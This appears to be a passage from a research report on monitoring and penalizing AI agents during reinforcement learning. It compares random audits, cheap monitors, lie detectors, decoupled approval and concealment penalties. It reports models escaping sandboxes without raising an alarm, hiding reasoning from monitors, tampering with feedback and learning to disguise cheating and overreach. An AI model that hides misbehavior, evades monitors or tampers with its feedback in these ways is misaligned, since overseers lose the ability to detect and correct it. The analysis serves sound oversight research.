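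Even 360 steps is short. With eight attempts per step, each run contained 2,880 attempts, compared with 102,400 in a 400-step run of the coding experiments with random-error monitors. If the model produced a successful disguise once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 2,880 would have only a 25% chance of containing one. The HackTrace results show that the model didn't find an easy way around the detector, but they are much weaker evidence about whether rare ones exist.

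Longer training doesn't necessarily expose every weakness in a detector, though. Once a penalty has made cheating rare, the model produces fewer disguised versions of it for training to reinforce. This helps a strong detector keep working, but it also means the detector is tested on fewer new cases. In one set of HackTrace runs, the AUC for steps 61–120 was calculated from only 36 cheating solutions, and its 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 1.

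The experiments also left the model few other ways to cheat. It couldn't edit the tests or access the wider software that graded its work. When Jiang and colleagues removed examples of test tampering from the detector's training data, its AUC for that kind of cheating was 0.76, compared with 0.97 when the examples were included. An agent with access to more files and tools could switch to a kind of overreach that the detector hadn't been trained on, even if it couldn't disguise the original kind.

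## How far random audits can make detection independent of the policy

A developer who draws cases by lot fixes the audit rate $q$, but the agent can still influence the recognition rate $r$. The sensitivity of detection to visibility is then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial v} = q\,r'(v)$$

which is zero only if the examiner recognizes open and hidden overreach equally well.

To deter overreach, the audit rate has to exceed $b/(Fr)$. With $b = 2$ and $F = 8$, a developer whose examiner recognizes 95% of overreach has to audit about 26% of cases. At a recognition rate of 50% the developer has to audit half of them, and below 25% even auditing every case doesn't deter overreach. A larger penalty lowers these rates, within the limits that noise and GRPO's rescaling impose. If the examiner flags 5% of innocent cases, the required rates rise to 28% and 56%, and no audit rate is enough once recognition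 falls to 30%.

The developer also needs a margin in case recognition falls during training. Suppose the developer measures a recognition rate of 95% at the start and audits 30% of cases, so the chance of detection is 28.5%. If the agent then finds a form of overreach that the examiner recognizes only 80% of the time, the chance falls to 24% for that form. Training will favor it unless the agent loses at least 0.08 points per unit from it in some other way.

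### Evidence that recognition is getting harder

The examiner is often another AI. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one advanced agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The institute tests models before release and tracks the properties that let monitors catch them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

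In one of the institute's tests, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to the news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which the institute identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

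The monitor therefore caught at most 55% of Mythos 5.2's attempts. At that recognition rate, the developer in the example would have to audit at least 45% of cases. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and they come from a pre-release version without its safeguards. They show what a model can do when a researcher asks it to escape, which is different from what a penalty would teach it.

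An examiner who also reads the reasoning may recognize more, but this advantage seems to be shrinking. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. By December, according to 凤凰网科技, the institute found that newer models were better at leaving out content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra also solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

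OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning, while better pretraining improves its ability to solve problems without writing the reasoning down. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes that reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models scale. If so, a recognition rate that a developer measured on one model may overestimate the rate for the next, even if the developer never penalizes anything in the reasoning.

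### Thorough review of a sample or a cheap monitor on everything

A developer can spend a budget on careful reviews of a few cases or on quick checks of all of them. Suppose careful reviews catch 95% of the open overreach in the cases they cover and 85% of the best-hidden overreach, while quick checks catch 60% of the open overreach and none of the best-hidden.

| | Careful review of a random 30% | Cheap monitor on every case |
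|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching open overreach | 28.5% | 60% |
| Chance of catching hidden overreach | 25.5% | 0% |
| Average score per unit, open | −0.28 | −2.8 |
| Average score per unit, hidden (before any cost of hiding) | −0.04 | +2 |
| Points gained per unit by hiding | 0.24 | 4.8 |

At the start of training, when most overreach is open, the cheap monitor catches twice as much overreach as the careful reviews and deters it ten times as strongly. But it also makes the incentive to hide overreach 20 times as strong, and once the agent has learned to hide it, overreach becomes worthwhile. The careful reviews remain just strong enough to deter both open and hidden overreach.

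The monitor costs less if one check costs under 30% as much as a review, which is nearly always true when the reviewer is a person. At ten minutes per review, a person would need about 5,100 hours to review 30% of the 102,400 attempts in one run of the coding experiments with random-error monitors. A developer would probably have to give most of the reviews to a strong model, so the results would again depend on how well that model recognizes hidden overreach.

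Even a random sample too small to deter anything can show whether an automated monitor still works. Wong and colleagues' biography probe caught only about 30% of the inventions that appeared in training, and in advance testing it had flagged 32% of acceptable biographies. If that share didn't change during training, the probe ended up flagging acceptable biographies about as often as invented ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart. Careful review of a few hundred random biographies would have revealed this, but counting flags alone might not have.

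### The same experts, sent by a detector or at random

In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of using expert labels in their lie-detection setup, where an undetected lie scores 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. In the first, experts label enough answers to train a detector and then review whatever it flags. In the second, the developer spends the same number of expert labels on answers drawn at random. If a share $f$ of answers are lies, the first method needs

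$$m = \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{f} + n\,\bigl[\,\text{TPR}\cdot f + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-f)\,\bigr]$$

labels, where $n$ is the total number of answers, $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number of lies needed to train the detector, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. The first term is large when lies are rare, because experts have to read many honest answers to find each one. With random checks, a lie scores $2 - 3m/n$ on average.

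The table uses 120,000 answers and detectors that catch 80% of lies, so a lie averages −0.4 points in every row under the first method.

| Share of answers that are lies | Lies used to train the detector | Expert labels | Average score of a lie if experts check at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 54,600 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 40,680 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 300 | 18,000 | 1.55 |

(The paper prints −0.29, 0.24 and 1.475 in the last column, which don't follow from its formula, but each is on the same side of the 1 point for the truth.)

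Random checks deter lying once experts label more than 40,000 answers, a third of the total. At the 50% share of lies in the main experiments, the detector therefore needs more expert labels than random checks do. It saves labels when lies are less common, especially if the developer accepts a cruder detector. The detector in the last row wrongly flags 5% of honest answers instead of 1%, but it needs only 300 lies for training and less than half the labels that random checks would require. By the same formula, it stops saving labels if lies make up less than about 1% of answers, because finding 300 lies then takes too many labels.

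The calculation assumes that experts recognize every lie they read. If they recognized only 80%, random checks would need 50,000 labels, and the 40,680 in the second row would no longer be enough.

It also assumes that the policy doesn't adapt to the detector, but the models trained with GRPO against weaker detectors did adapt. Under random checks, the lies those detectors missed would still get an average reward of $2 - 3m/n$, as long as the experts recognized them. The detector therefore saves the most when the policy can't explore much, and a developer who relies on those savings with GRPO may be paying for labels that no longer deter lying.

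### Rating actions the agent didn't take

Besides disguising its overreach, an agent can interfere with the check itself, for instance by editing a log before the monitor reads it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a way to stop training from rewarding this. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one, $a$, while a supervisor rates the other, $k$, and the rating makes $k$ more or less likely.

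Let $\delta(k)$ be the supervisor's true rating, and suppose that carrying out $a$ shifts whatever rating comes back by $c(a)$. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(k) + c(a))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\bigr]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so raising some of them lowers others. Tampering therefore adds noise to training but doesn't push it in any direction. In ordinary training, $a$ and $k$ are the same action, so the split isn't possible and training reinforces tampering for the higher score it produces.

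Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The program stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Supervisor rates the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
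| Supervisor rates a separate action (decoupled approval) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

In an earlier test, the detector caught all the tampering by an agent that had played no part in the detector's training. The agent trained against the detector learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval used no detector, yet tampering was no more common than when the agent could not reach the feedback.

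Much of the improvement came from the ratings themselves. They cover an action's long-term consequences, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a later chance to tamper. The supervisor was also a network trained on the true scores, so its ratings were accurate by design. Training took about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. An action that raises only its own rating breaks the assumption. Decoupling also doesn't help against disguise, since a supervisor who takes a proposed deletion for routine cleaning will approve it. It can even make a disguised deletion harder to recognize, because the folder can be compared before and after only once the deletion has happened. The developer would have to try each proposed action in a separate copy of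 the folder or ask the supervisor to predict its effects.

### Dropping flagged attempts

Another option is to discard flagged attempts instead of penalizing them. In coding experiments, Wong and colleagues excluded flagged answers from both the group average and the policy-gradient update. With a probe as the monitor, this completely prevented the internal drift that had made the probe less reliable under penalties. One likely reason is that discarded answers don't push the policy away from whatever the probe reacts to. But the model still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had always missed, and discarding answers did not help when the monitors were judges.

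When overreach gains 2 points and has a 30% chance of detection, a penalty of 8 points is enough to deter it. If the developer instead drops the attempts it catches, the other 70% still score 2 points against 0 for careful work, so training reinforces overreach. The same is true at any detection chance below 100%. Hidden overreach is also caught and dropped less often than open overreach, so it spreads faster.

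Dropping works better when the unwanted behavior scores less than success at the real task. In the medical-advice experiments, a correct answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis earned half a point. Wong and colleagues combined dropping with a more sensitive probe and easier questions, and all three changes contributed. Agreement with wrong diagnoses was 22.4 percentage points lower than with unmonitored training, about the same as in a model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by only 1.2 points. In the biography task, dropping answers slightly weakened the effect.

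The method also wastes data. The more sensitive probe flagged 48% of the innocent held-out medical answers. Heavy filtering leaves more groups with identical scores, so it has much the same effect as a smaller batch.

### Penalizing concealment itself

A developer could also penalize hiding, but Tabbach and Nussim's warning that punishing avoidance can backfire applies here too. The punishment makes avoidance riskier, but also more valuable, because an offender who avoids detection escapes both punishments.

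The earlier worked example shows the same effect. Visibility $v$ was also the chance of detection, and hiding lowered the policy's score by $\frac{c}{2}(1-v)^2$ points, with $c = 10$. Suppose the developer also subtracts $G(1-v)$ points for concealment whenever a check catches the overreach. The expected extra penalty is $G\,v(1-v)$, which is largest at $v = 0.5$ and falls to zero for a policy that hides completely. It therefore pushes the policy toward openness when $v$ is above 0.5 and toward more hiding when $v$ is below 0.5.

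For a policy that overreaches by one unit, the table shows where visibility settles.

| Penalty for overreach | Visibility without the extra penalty | Visibility with $G = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Punishing concealment makes the policy more open and strengthens the deterrent when the penalty is 4, but when the penalty is 8, it makes the policy hide completely, and then neither penalty has any effect.

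Tabbach and Nussim found that regulating avoidance in advance, for example by taxing the means of avoiding detection, reduces both avoidance and crime where it is feasible. Making lawyers and accountants liable for helping with avoidance works similarly, because it raises the price of their help. Training can do the equivalent by deducting reward each time the agent uses a tool that the monitor can't follow, whether or not a check finds any overreach. This penalizes hiding without increasing its benefit. In the worked example with a penalty of 8, doubling $c$ to 20 doubles the amount of overreach from which training can start and still reach restraint, from 0.94 units to 1.88.

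The deduction requires a reliable count of how often the agent uses the tool, and the agent loses as many points for honest use as for dishonest use. Taking half a point for every use of the editing tool would discourage ordinary edits along with hidden deletions. A deduction for writing to the monitor's own log would discourage much less honest work, because few tasks require writing there.
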